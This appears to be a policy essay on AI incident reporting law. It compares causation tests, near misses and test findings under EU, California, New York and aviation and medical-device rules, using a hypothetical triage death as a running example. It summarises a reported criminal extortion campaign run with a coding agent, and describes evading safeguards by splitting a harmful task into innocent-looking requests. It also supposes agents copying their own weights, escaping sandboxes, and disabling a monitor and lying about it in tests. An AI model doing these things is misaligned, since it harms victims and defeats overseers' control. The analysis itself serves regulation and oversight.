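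Investigators can also rerun a conversation with an AI model as often as they like. Stopping and restarting a medicine can provide some evidence of cause, as with the itching after cetirizine, but nobody would repeat a fatal dose. If the assistant gave the same bad advice in 300 of 1,000 attempts with the clinic's instructions and in 12 of 1,000 without them, the instructions would be the main problem. If the two figures were about equal, the model would be the more likely cause. Neither result would show that the advice killed the patient, which a doctor would have to judge.

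A low standard of suspicion for reporting is more attractive for AI than for drugs because much of the evidence about cause can come after the report, provided somebody has kept the right records. According to Sidhu and colleagues, investigators need technical records, such as how users interacted with the system and any changes to its permissions, and organisational ones, such as who approved a change to its design. They add that deployers may be unable to monitor some of what users give a model, and that logging users' data raises privacy concerns.

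A report based on suspicion can still state how strong the suspicion is. Sidhu and colleagues describe a classification scheme for the AI Incident Database that labels each technical cause of failure as "known" or "potential". The database accepts "alleged" harms in which an AI system is "implicated", which is close to the drug rule's approach.

### A death after bad triage advice

The clinic's case shows how much attribution depends on what each party knows. On day 1, a man tells the assistant that his chest feels tight and his jaw aches. The clinic has instructed the assistant to offer a routine appointment unless a patient reports severe pain. He doesn't call the pain severe, so the assistant books him in for day 4. He dies at home on day 2, and a cardiologist later estimates that he would have had a 40% chance of survival with immediate treatment. On day 6, his daughter finds the conversation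 on his phone and shows it to the clinic. On day 20, the clinic complains to the model's developer.

The clinic has its own instructions and the patient's records, and on day 6 it learns that he died after following the advice. The developer knows which version of the model answered and how it performed in safety tests. It may have a log of the conversation and may have seen similar ones from other clinics, but it does not learn of the death until day 20. The daughter may be the only person who knows that her father was about to call an ambulance when he read the reply.

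The clinic would have to report under the EU's rules for high-risk systems. The AI Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use. It treats a company that builds a system and puts it into service under its own name as the "provider", even if another company trained the model. A provider has 10 days to report a death after becoming aware of the incident, so the clinic's deadline would be day 16. It could send an incomplete report first.

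Whether the death qualifies depends on how one reads the ambiguous but-for test. The clinic would have to report the death if a reasonable likelihood that the advice caused it is enough. If the advice had to be the probable cause, the clinic could argue that the man would most likely have died anyway.

The form that goes with the draft guidance also makes it less clear when the 10 days start. The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025) has separate fields for the date of the incident, the date it was detected and the date the company became aware that it was reportable. For the clinic, these might be day 2, day 6 and, after a week of legal advice, day 13. If the 10 days ran from the last of these, the deadline would be day 23, and a longer legal review would delay it further. Counting from detection on day 6 fits the purpose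 of an early warning much better.

This duty does not apply yet. Following the EU's recent amendments, reporting starts on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as triage, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (Latvia's central bank, *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*). If the assistant also counts as a medical device, the clinic would report only infringements of fundamental rights under the AI Act, and the death would come under medical device law.

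The developer's duty under the Code already applies if the developer has signed it and its model is among the most capable. The developer would probably have to report, because a 40% chance that better advice would have saved the man seems enough for a reasonable suspicion. The 10-day period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, so its deadline would be day 30.

If the clinic never complained, that period might never start. The draft guidance requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to tell the provider within 24 hours, but "provider" here means the provider of the system, not the developer of the model. If the clinic had bought the assistant from a software company, it would have had to tell that company by day 7. If the company hadn't answered within 24 hours, the clinic would have had to report the incident itself. Because the clinic built the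 assistant, it has nobody to notify except the authorities. The Code commits model developers to telling clinics how to report problems to them, but it can't commit clinics to reporting those problems.

Investigators could also lose evidence because of this gap. Under the draft guidance, a provider must inform the authorities before altering a system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The clinic can keep its instructions unchanged, but the developer controls the model and could replace it or delete old logs before day 20 without knowing that anyone had died.

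The American AI laws would not require anyone to report the death, because it fits none of their four kinds of critical safety incident. The device rule would cover the death if the FDA regarded the assistant as a medical device and the clinic as its manufacturer. The clinic would then have to report the death within 30 calendar days of learning of it.

| Rule | Link required | Does the death qualify? | Who reports, and by when |
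|---|---|---|---|
| EU draft guidance for high-risk systems (from December 2027) | The harm would not have occurred without the incident, or would be unlikely to have occurred | Probably, but a 40% chance of survival leaves room for argument | The clinic, by day 16 |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer suspects a causal link "with reasonable likelihood" | Yes | The developer, by day 30, if someone tells it on day 20 |
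| California, New York and Illinois | "Results in" or "causing" for weights and loss of control; "materially contribute" for a catastrophe | No | Nobody |
| US medical device rule | The device "may have caused or contributed to" the death | Yes, if the assistant is a medical device | The clinic, as manufacturer, by day 36 |

Gailmard and colleagues note that companies building on general-purpose models are so numerous and varied that regulating them directly is difficult, and that some proposals would place duties on the models' developers instead. A few large developers would be easier to supervise than thousands of clinics. But a developer can't report a death it hasn't heard about, so making developers responsible for reporting would work only if clinics also had to pass on what they knew. The drug rule has a similar arrangement for packers and distributors.

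### When the user is a criminal

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025 describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish the data unless the victims paid, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. Claude wrote code, chose which data to take, analysed the victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and drafted the ransom notes. Anthropic banned the accounts, built a new tool to detect similar activity and shared technical details with the authorities.

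One view is that the user is responsible for such an event. The criminal chose to commit extortion, and a carmaker does not notify the government whenever someone uses one of its cars in a robbery. The police should deal with criminals. A developer often can't tell a criminal from a security professional testing a client's network, so a duty to report misuse could lead it to report innocent customers. The draft guidance partly supports this view by excluding wrong, unexpected use, but cybercrime no longer fits that exclusion because so many cases are public that no developer could call it unexpected.

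The other view is that a failed safeguard is an adverse event attributable to the developer, whoever exploited it. Carmakers do not claim to stop criminals from using their cars, but AI developers train their models to refuse harmful requests and monitor their users for abuse. If a criminal gets past those safeguards, others can probably use the same method. Only the developer can see how the method worked, which police reports from the 17 victims would not show, and only the developer can fix the weakness for all of its users at once.

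The Code reflects the second view. The root cause analysis in a developer's final report must cover safeguards that someone bypassed as well as those that failed, and the Code suggests that developers collect information about breaches of their usage restrictions and the incidents that follow. An attack like the one on the 17 organisations would probably count as a serious cybersecurity breach, which has a five-day reporting deadline.

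SB 53 would not require a report. Even if all 17 victims had paid $1 million each, the total would have been less than 2% of the law's $1 billion threshold.

Separating fault from the duty to report resolves much of the disagreement. A criminal can be entirely to blame for a harm while the developer has the most useful information about it. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* argues that if someone downstream strips the safeguards from a model that the developer hosts, the developer's liability should fall and the deployer's or user's should rise. That seems fair as a rule about who should pay, but it doesn't justify keeping the method used to remove the safeguards secret from a regulator.

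The argument that only the user is responsible for misuse may also become less persuasive as models make more of the decisions. In the experiment on causal judgements, participants held the human more responsible when the human had chosen both the goal and the means, and held the AI more responsible when the human chose the goal and the AI worked out how to achieve it. The extortion case was roughly of the second kind.

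Even so, a failed safeguard would be a poor trigger for reporting by itself. A criminal can split an attack into requests that each look harmless, such as a program that lists the computers on a network, a summary of a company's accounts and a firmly worded letter. Each safeguard might then work as designed, and the attack would not have to be reported. A developer with no safeguards would never have to report anything. A better rule would require a report whenever a model has materially helped someone cause serious harm, and would have the developer state which safeguards existed and what happened to them.

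The word "deployer" can cause confusion. Allmendinger and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database lists the hackers in one incident as deployers, alongside Meta, whose AI system they had exploited. They instead applied the EU's definitions, under which a person who uses an AI system privately is not a deployer. If a law gave reporting duties to "deployers" without defining the term, those duties could also apply to hackers.

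### Models that anyone can download

If the clinic ran an open-weight model on its own computers, the developer would have no log of the conversation and might not know that the clinic used its model. The clinic's duty under the EU's high-risk rules would stay the same, because it depends on the system and not on who hosts the model. The developer's duty under the Code would start only if it learned of the death from someone or from a news report.

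Misuse is even harder to attribute, because a criminal can download a model, train it not to refuse and run it where no company monitors its use. The victims will see the attack but probably won't know that a model was used. If the police later find a copy on a seized computer, it may have been modified and renamed, and the original developer may not hear of it for months, if at all.

Developers of open-weight models can learn about some of this through monitoring. The Code's examples include watching software repositories, known malware, public forums and social media for patterns of use, and tracing a model's outputs with watermarks or similar techniques. These methods are better suited to detecting misuse that leaves public traces, such as the release of a popular modified version with its safeguards removed, and would not have identified the case of the clinic's patient.

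A developer of an open-weight model can't withdraw copies that people have downloaded, so a report is less useful for stopping the harm. It could still help a government warn other clinics or potential victims, and help the developer decide whether to release its next model the same way. The developer would want to know, for example, whether removing the safeguards took a skilled team six weeks or one person an afternoon.

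Rules based on what a developer discovers therefore place a heavier burden on companies that host their models, because they see more. They also give every developer some reason not to look for incidents. The Code reduces this problem by committing developers to make a reasonable effort to look. SB 53 reduces it only slightly, by requiring large developers to describe how they identify incidents. For open-weight models, most of the useful reports will have to come from deployers, victims and the police.

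### Several reports of one event

If both the clinic and the developer report the death, the authorities could count it twice. The daughter might complain as well, and a journalist might write about it. Allmendinger and colleagues faced this problem when they combined three public databases. They merged records that described the same event and treated later lawsuits and investigations as part of the original incident, which left 9,001 incidents.

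Two AI models that labeled the incidents agreed more closely on who had provided the AI system than on who had deployed it. Their agreement scores were 0.86–0.92 for the provider and 0.66–0.84 for the deployer, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. News reports may be less clear about the deployer's role, which could make it difficult for an agency to match reports by company name.

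A shared reference number would solve much of this. The Commission's form for high-risk systems already has a field for a number that the authority assigns to the incident. If the clinic gave that number to the developer with its complaint, the authorities could link the two reports. But the clinic's report would go to a national market surveillance authority and the developer's to the AI Office, so the two bodies would also have to share their records.

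Duplicate reports are worth some trouble because they contain different information. The clinic's report would explain what happened to the patient, and the developer's what happened inside the model. If a rule avoided duplicates by assigning each event to the more responsible company, the companies would again argue about fault, and some events would go unreported in the meantime.

Missing reports are probably the more serious problem. Allmendinger and colleagues found that, in their securities filings, companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. This suggests that without a law written for AI incidents, the public record depends almost entirely on other people noticing them. The figure does not predict how companies would respond to such a law, because securities filings are meant for investors.

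### Can a report be used against the company that files it?

A developer that reports a death may be giving the family's lawyers evidence. US drug and device regulations and the EU's Code all state that a report is not in itself an admission. According to act legal, it remains to be seen whether the EU's assurance will hold in practice. Because the Code is voluntary, a national court hearing a claim for damages may not consider itself bound by it.

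SB 53 has no comparable statement. It exempts reports from the public records law, so a journalist or competitor cannot use that law to obtain one, but the exemption does not by itself prevent a court from ordering a company to produce its own copy. SB 53 also preserves remedies under other laws, and the state can share reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies.

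New York gives developers a little more protection. The New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026) says that nothing in the law prevents a large developer from asserting that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for the harm. If loss of control over an AI model injured someone, the developer could therefore report the incident and still argue in court that the deployer's instructions were to blame. The section also says the law creates no private right of action, so an injured person can't sue a developer merely for failing to report.

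When Governor Hochul signed the original bill, the lawyers Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, described letting companies point to what third parties controlled as an effort to "dampen the sting of liability". The final text preserves the developer's right to make that argument but, unlike a rule that a report is no admission, does not stop the other side from using the report as evidence against the developer. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that produced the final version, also leaves existing rights and remedies in place. The new office that receives the reports must consider passing them to the state's Attorney General, who can sue developers.

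The wording of the reporting trigger can ease or worsen this problem. Under both SB 53 and New York's law, a report must explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. For a loss of control, the developer would have to write that its model escaped control and that this caused a death or an injury, which is most of what a plaintiff would want to prove. A developer reporting under the Code only has to write that it suspects a link. The stricter causal test therefore produces fewer reports and makes each one legally riskier to file.

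## Should near misses be reportable?

The European Commission's Code of Practice defines a near miss as "a situation in which a serious incident could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". For example, a model might give wrong dosing advice that a pharmacist corrects before it harms a patient.

A developer that has signed the Code does not have to report a near miss by itself. The Code asks for near-miss data only in reports about serious incidents. In those reports, the developer must describe any patterns in its monitoring that seem connected to the incident, and the Code gives near misses as an example. Suppose a model gives five people dangerous dosing advice in spring and pharmacists catch all five cases, but a sixth person dies in August. The developer's initial report on the death could leave out the five earlier cases.

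Near misses can also reach the AI Office by a slower route. Before releasing a model, a signatory must write a "Model Report" justifying why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. If a near miss materially undermines that justification, the signatory must reassess the risks, update the report and send it to the AI Office within five business days of approving the update. A near miss involving another company's similar model can also trigger this requirement. But the signatory decides whether the near miss materially undermined the justification, and it has a "reasonable amount of time" to finish the update. The AI Office would then receive a revised argument that the model is safe, with a note on why the signatory revised it.

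The Code's recitals warn that by the time a developer learns of a serious incident, information about what led to it may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented". This is a good argument for asking for information before one occurs. The Code instead has developers keep track of such information in advance, so regulators depend on each developer to recognise what matters in its own records.

### How aviation collects near misses

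In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its way into Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots and the controller had understood an approach clearance differently. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA has run since 1976, lets the whole industry share such warnings. It barely defines a near miss. The Federal Aviation Administration's circular *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) invites pilots, controllers, mechanics and anyone else to report "actual or potential" deficiencies in aviation safety. Reporters do not have to show that a crash was likely. The system's promise of confidentiality does not cover accidents or crimes, and NASA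 forwards reports of them to the responsible agencies with the reporter's identity attached. Most other reports describe near misses and hazards.

Pilots have a personal reason to report, because a report can spare them a penalty. This protection applies only if the violation was inadvertent, the pilot reports it within 10 days, and the FAA has not found the pilot guilty of another violation in the previous five years. Shackelford's *FAA Updates Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, a law firm's note, explains that the programme waives only the sanction, so the FAA can still find that the pilot broke the rules. A pilot who drifts 400 feet off her assigned altitude and reports it could therefore have a violation on her record but no suspension.

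The FAA asked NASA to receive the reports because it recognised that its own enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the system, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. Pilots seem to trust it. It received an average of 11,000 reports a month in 2025, according to AIN's *ACSF ASAP Reports Dip Altitude Deviation Still Tops* (2025).

Specialists read each report, remove anything that could identify the reporter and, if they see a wider danger, alert an organisation that can act on it. *CALLBACK*, the system's NASA newsletter, gives a figure of over 8,150, which appears to be the number of these alerts. That would be about one alert for every 280 of the 2.3 million reports NASA has received.

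These figures show that people will report near misses in large numbers and that some reports lead to warnings. They do not show how many crashes the warnings prevented, which is much harder to establish. The same limitation applies to a separate aviation programme that takes reports from airline and charter employees without tying them to enforcement. The Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF, 2026) finds that this separation makes people more willing to describe their own errors. Altitude deviations and aircraft passing too close together have consistently made up about 32% of its reports for three years. The foundation considers the data good for showing where risk is concentrated, but not for measuring how much the risk has changed. When reports dipped in 2025, it cautioned that safety might have improved or fewer employees might have taken part, according to AIN.

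### Malfunctions that could recur

Medical device manufacturers must report some near misses. Under Part 803 of the FDA's regulations, they must report a malfunction, even one that hurt nobody, if its recurrence in the device or a similar one they sell would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury.

Suppose an infusion pump starts delivering ten times the set dose, and a nurse standing beside it switches it off before the patient is harmed. The manufacturer would still have to report the pump, because it has to consider what would probably happen if the malfunction happened again, perhaps with nobody in the room. It would not have to report a pump whose screen showed the wrong date, unless the date affected treatment.

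Under the device rule, manufacturers must judge whether the same malfunction would be *likely* to cause serious harm if it happened again, without the luck that saved the first patient. This is more useful than asking whether that patient could have died, because almost any event could have ended badly if enough details had been different, and people can always argue about which details to change. Manufacturers still have to exercise judgement, but about a fault they know occurred.

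The rule also gives the work to the company best placed to do it. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries but not malfunctions, because a nurse can see that a pump has failed but may not know whether others will fail the same way.

The FDA says it receives over two million medical device reports a year, counting deaths, injuries and malfunctions together. So a mandatory system can collect near misses on a large scale, though the total is weak evidence of how much the agency learns from a typical malfunction report.

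A general-purpose model does not fit this rule neatly because it has no single intended use, but its developer's safeguards do have intended functions. If a developer tells regulators that its model is safe to release partly because a filter blocks instructions for making weapons, a failure of that filter is a malfunction in the ordinary sense. A rule for AI could make such a failure reportable if a recurrence would be likely to lead to serious harm.

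### How near misses entered and left US law

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have made some near misses reportable. AGORA's copy of the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), defines a safety incident as one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" by any of four means: a model acting autonomously other than at a user's request, the theft or escape of its weights, a critical failure of controls, or unauthorised use to cause or enable critical harm. Critical harm broadly meant mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from listed causes.

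New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in June 2025, used much the same list but a different test. An incident had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm" (AGORA, *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, 2025). Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

A near miss can be reportable under one test and not the other. Suppose an agent tries to copy its own weights to an outside server, and the transfer fails because the server is full. Under SB 1047, the developer could argue that the attempt had not *increased* any risk, since the weights never left and the model is no more dangerous than it was the day before. Under the RAISE Act, the attempt would only have to be *evidence* of a greater risk, and it surely is evidence that the danger was greater than the developer had thought. The RAISE Act's wording was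 therefore better suited to near misses, which mostly reveal dangers that already exist, though people could still have argued about what baseline to measure the increase against.

Both tests applied only to catastrophes. Neither would have covered the pharmacist's correction, or any other near miss that threatened one person.

California's SB 53 began with a different approach. The July 2025 version made any unauthorised access to a model's weights reportable, even if no one was hurt, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. It also covered any case of a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls, except in tests designed to elicit that behaviour. Developers would not have had to judge how much either event had increased the risk of a catastrophe. Loss of control was reportable only if it caused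 harm, but financial loss or property damage was enough, so this version would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face.

By September, legislators had limited the first and third of these to incidents involving death or bodily injury, and deception to cases involving materially increased catastrophic risk. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the narrowing among changes made "to address opposition concerns". Newsom had written in his veto message for SB 1047 that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action", but the bill he signed a year later mostly requires reports only after someone has been hurt.

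New York Governor Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amendment repealed the whole article and adopted California's definitions. In her signing memo, reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, Hochul called the changes "clarifications". Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* lists changes to the size of company covered, the penalties and the start date, but does not mention that most near misses were no longer reportable.

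| Text | Events without harm that a developer would have to report |
|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed in September 2024) | Autonomous behaviour, theft or escape of weights, critical failure of controls, or unauthorised use, if the event "demonstrably increases the risk" of critical harm |
| RAISE Act as first passed (June 2025) | Nearly the same four kinds, if the event gives "demonstrable evidence" of increased risk |
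| SB 53 in July 2025 | Any unauthorised access to weights; any deception of the developer to subvert controls, outside tests designed to elicit it |
| SB 53 as enacted and the final RAISE Act | Only such deception, and only if it also demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |

The stated purpose of the final New York law is still broader than its definition. According to the opening findings in the New York State Senate's text, reporting should keep authorities "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks". The office that receives the reports could bring near misses back without a new law, because, as Morrison Foerster points out, it may impose additional reporting requirements. It would have to decide whether a rule on near misses would add to the legislature's definition or try to overrule it.

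### What a near miss can teach

Serious AI accidents have been rare so far, but OpenAI's reported losses of control in testing suggest that warning signs are not. A regulator that receives reports only of catastrophes may have nothing to study for years, then more than it can handle at once. Frequent events are also easier to analyse than rare ones.

A near miss can reveal more than an accident about which safeguards work. If an agent gets past its developer's sandbox and account limits before a network monitor stops it, investigators learn that two safeguards failed and one held. Other developers can then check whether they have a similar monitor. Gailmard and colleagues include near misses in their account of adverse event reporting, which they consider valuable partly because it exposes rare but severe dangers.

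The case for reporting near misses assumes that they have the same causes as disasters. In aviation they often do. An aircraft at the wrong altitude is plainly closer to a collision, and investigators have studied enough crashes to know which errors tend to come before them. The connection is less certain for AI because there have been too few AI disasters to compare near misses with. If an agent ignores an instruction not to edit a file, the same fault might one day lead it to disable a power station, or the fault might be limited to instructions about files.

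That uncertainty is a good reason to collect near misses, since nobody can find the connection without records, but a weaker reason to make companies report them. A voluntary system like ASRS can accept events whose importance is unknown, but a law that fines companies for not reporting has to specify which events they must report.

### Who decides what could have happened?

If the legal test is only whether harm "could have" followed, two developers may report very different numbers of events because one has more cautious lawyers. A developer can always find a reason why a near miss would not have become a disaster, such as that someone would have noticed, the target had backups, or the agent would have stopped by itself. A nervous compliance officer could decide that nearly any event could have led to harm.

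One way to narrow the disagreement is to apply the device rule's test of what would be likely to happen if the same failure recurred. AI developers can often measure this by rerunning the model. Suppose a monitor stops an agent that is about to delete a customer's records. The developer could recreate the situation with fake records, turn the monitor off and run the agent 1,000 times. If the agent deletes the records in 300 runs, the danger was real, but if it stops to ask permission in all but two, the monitor prevented something that would rarely have happened.

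An agent may behave differently in such a test if it detects that the records are fake, and the developer cannot recreate a bystander who happened to notice something odd. The test also takes time, so it would suit a follow-up better than a 72-hour report. The initial report could describe what happened, including which safeguard failed and what stopped the harm, and leave the estimate until later.

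### Will developers admit to near misses?

Regulators are especially dependent on companies to disclose near misses, because often nobody outside the company knows about them. Family, a doctor and perhaps the police will know about a death, but when an agent nearly copies its weights, the evidence is a log on the developer's own servers. A regulator would struggle to discover that the developer had failed to report it. The threat of a penalty for not reporting is therefore weaker, and developers have more reason to stay silent if they could be penalised for what a report reveals.

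The original RAISE Act handled near-miss reporting badly. It required developers to send reports directly to both the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division. It also prohibited deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the Attorney General could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one. A developer that reported "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk" would therefore have given the Attorney General evidence that it might have violated that prohibition.

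The final Act makes reporting safer for developers. Reports go first to an office in the Department of Financial Services, the maximum penalties are a tenth of what they were, and the ban on unreasonably risky deployment has been removed. But a developer can still face a penalty for failing to follow its own safety framework, and a frank account of a near miss might well reveal such a failure. The amendment that made these changes also removed from the reporting requirement most of the events for which developers most needed the protection.

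A limited waiver could answer much of this objection. Following the aviation model, the state could waive penalties for an inadvertent lapse if the developer reported the near miss within, say, 10 days. It could still penalise violations that were deliberate or repeated, or that had caused harm. Developers would then have a reason to report promptly, and the state could also order changes.

Anonymity would be harder to protect in AI than in aviation. ASRS protects individuals, and a pilot whose name is removed from a report is hard to identify among hundreds of thousands of others. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a report about an agent that escaped a sandbox by exploiting a particular flaw might identify the company to anyone in the field, even with every name removed. A reporting system for AI could still take reports from individual engineers, who might see near misses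 that their managers would prefer not to classify as near misses. Those engineers would be easier to identify than pilots, so they would need protection from their employers as well as from the state.

Gailmard and colleagues warn that broad or ambiguous reporting duties can discourage participation or produce poor data. They recommend compulsory reporting for narrowly defined, severe events and voluntary reporting for the rest. Near misses are hard to place in that scheme because severity could mean the harm done or the harm threatened. If an agent almost disabled a hospital's systems but did no harm, reporting would be voluntary under the first meaning and compulsory under the second. The device rule uses the second meaning, which seems better for events that could kill many people, since the first would make reporting compulsory only after the deaths.

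### A near miss and an ordinary blocked request

Developers of popular models block many harmful requests. It would make no sense to report each one as a near miss, because a refusal is usually evidence that a safeguard works. It is hard to write a reporting rule that excludes these refusals and still covers cases in which safeguards failed and luck prevented the harm.

Suppose a developer relies on two safeguards to keep its model from helping with cyberattacks. It has trained the model to refuse such requests, and a separate filter checks each answer before the user sees it. Three users want a program that would permanently damage a city's water pumps.

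The first user asks for it directly, and the model refuses. This is an ordinary blocked request. The first safeguard worked as expected, the second was still available, and the developer learned nothing new about the risk.

The second user splits the job into 40 requests that each look harmless. The model answers them all, the filter passes every answer, and the user assembles a working program. When he launches it, the utility happens to have taken its control system offline for maintenance, so the program cannot connect. The police later find it on his computer and contact the developer. This is a near miss because both safeguards failed, and the pumps were unharmed only because of maintenance that the developer knew nothing about. If the same failure recurred while the control system was online, a city could lose its water supply.

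The third user finds a wording that gets the model to write the program, but the filter blocks the answer. He ends up with nothing, like the first user, although one safeguard has failed. Whether this should be reportable depends on how much protection the filter provides. Suppose the model writes 400 dangerous programs a month. If the filter misses one in 100, about four reach users every month, and a serious attack may be inevitable. If it misses one in 100,000, one reaches a user about every 21 years.

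The developer should be wary of the second figure, the filter's miss rate. A request sophisticated enough to get past the model may also get past the filter, so a miss rate measured on crude requests could be far too low for sophisticated ones. The developer would need to test the filter on answers to requests that had already got past the model.

On this reasoning, a law could require a prompt report about the second user and none about the first. For the third, it could require a single report about the flaw, including how often it had occurred. The developer would have to file that report promptly if its tests showed that dangerous answers were likely to get through, and could otherwise include the count in a periodic report.

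None of the American definitions draws the line quite there. SB 53 and the final RAISE Act would cover none of the three, because nobody was hurt and the model did not deceive its developer. SB 1047 might have covered the second user, because it counted precise instructions for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, but only if the attack could have caused mass casualties or $500 million of damage. The original RAISE Act probably would not have covered him even then. Apart from weapons of mass destruction, its definition of critical harm was limited to models acting with no meaningful human intervention, and a person directed this attack throughout.

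## Should dangerous capabilities or behaviour found in testing be reportable?

Developers often learn that a model is dangerous by testing it, before anyone has come close to being harmed. Suppose a developer tests a new model's hacking ability and it breaks into 30 of 50 practice servers, compared with 12 for its predecessor. The developer has measured a capability, but nothing has gone wrong. The result may even be welcome, because the same skill helps customers find weaknesses in their own software.

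The researchers then test whether the model will deceive them by giving it an easy chance to switch off a dummy monitor. It switches the monitor off and lies about it. This is bad behaviour, but the researchers set up the situation to provoke it. Later they repeat the hacking test on a network that somebody has connected to the internet by mistake, and the model harms a real company by breaking into its server.

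California's SB 53 doesn't treat even a dangerous capability measured in testing as a critical safety incident. It also excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it. If a test affects the outside world, the usual conditions apply, so the break-in would generally be reportable only if it injured someone or caused a catastrophe. New York and Illinois use the same definitions.

### The exclusion for evaluations

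Under SB 53, developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring only if this happens "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", as quoted in *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, a summary on an online forum. The exclusion applies only to deception. If a model escaped control during a test and injured a technician, the developer would have to report it whatever the test was for.

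There is a good reason for the exclusion. When researchers build a test to see whether a model will deceive them, a positive result mostly shows that the test works, and they may deliberately run it thousands of times.

The exclusion is hard to apply because it depends on the purpose of the test, which the developer knows best. A developer that runs a broad test for "any kind of misconduct" could argue that it designed the test to elicit deception, among other things. Training is also a doubtful case, because a model may deceive its developer while practising tasks, and practice is not obviously an evaluation. A written test plan, dated before the test began, would settle most of these disputes, but SB 53 does not require one.

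The exclusion also removes some of the best evidence of increased risk. A developer that catches a model lying once in ordinary use can't tell how often it lies. In a test, the developer can repeat the same situation 2,000 times and find that the old model lied in three runs and the new one in 260. That is much clearer evidence than a single lie, but it is not an incident under SB 53.

### Slower routes to the state

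Under SB 53, test findings can also reach the state or the public in other ways. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a "transparency report" that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. The developer may redact these reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It could therefore report that a model is below the company's threshold for cyberattacks without revealing how far below.

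SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objects that this gives companies a reason to avoid the subject. Another replies that companies can't avoid it entirely because they have to publish the summaries, and that the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Both seem right, since developers have to write something, but cautious lawyers will probably keep it short.

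A developer doesn't need a transparency report for models it uses only internally. The state learns about those models from the quarterly summaries that large developers send to Cal OES, although a developer can set "another reasonable schedule" in writing. Officials can learn about a model from these summaries long before the public hears of it, but few will read them because the agency must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. SB 53 lets the state pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the legislature and the federal government, but that provision does not mention the summaries, and the agency's annual public report covers only incidents.

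An employee can report a danger sooner, without waiting for an event or an injury. SB 53 protects certain employees who tell the Attorney General or a federal authority that their company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The state can't rely on these reports, though, because they depend on somebody being willing to risk their career.

Suppose a developer sent its last summary on 2 January, found a dangerous capability in an internally used model on 5 January, and plans to release the model in June.

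| Route | What it contains | When the finding would arrive | Who would see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical safety incident report | One of four kinds of event | Never, unless such an event occurs | Cal OES, which may pass it on |
| Internal-use summary | The developer's summary of its risk assessments | Early April | Cal OES staff who need to know |
| Transparency report | A summary of results, possibly redacted | June | The public |
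| Employee's disclosure | Whatever the employee knows | Any time | The Attorney General or a federal authority |

How much the delay matters depends on what the information is for. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, describes the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy. A three-month wait does little harm to that aim, but it is much too long if the developer's agents are already using the new capability on systems connected to the internet.

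### What drug companies report from the laboratory

US drug regulators ask for some test findings much sooner. Before a drug goes on sale, its maker tests it on people under an "investigational new drug" application to the FDA. The reporting rule for these trials dates from the FDA's *Investigational New Drug Safety Reporting Requirements for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2010), and eCFR's *IND safety reporting* has the current text.

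A company running a drug trial must report any finding from animal or laboratory testing that suggests "a significant risk in humans exposed to the drug", whether the tests were its own or someone else's. Examples include evidence that the drug causes cancer or birth defects, or that it badly damages an organ at or near the dose people are expected to take. The company has 15 calendar days to tell the FDA and every doctor running a trial with the drug, even if all the human volunteers feel well.

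The rule also gives a guide to what counts as significant. Such a finding would "ordinarily" lead to a safety-related change, for example in the trial's plan or in what volunteers are told before they agree to take part. An AI rule could similarly make a test result reportable if it would ordinarily lead a developer to strengthen a safeguard, delay a release or restrict a model's internal use. The word "ordinarily" matters because, without it, a developer could avoid reporting by changing nothing.

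Other parts of the rule are harder to apply to AI. Toxicologists can compare the dose in a rat with the dose in a person, but AI researchers have no such scale. The nearest equivalent may be the test conditions. Testing a model with its safeguards off is a little like giving a very high dose. It shows what could happen if the safeguards failed or someone stole the model, but it is a poor guide to what ordinary customers will experience.

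Many customers want a model that is good at finding flaws in software, unlike a drug side effect such as liver damage, which nobody wants. If developers had to report every improvement in a model's hacking ability, they would be reporting much of what they are trying to achieve.

The biggest difference is that drug companies must run safety tests before they can begin a human trial. The American AI laws require large developers to explain how they assess catastrophic risk but do not prescribe particular tests, so a developer can avoid many reportable findings by not looking for them.

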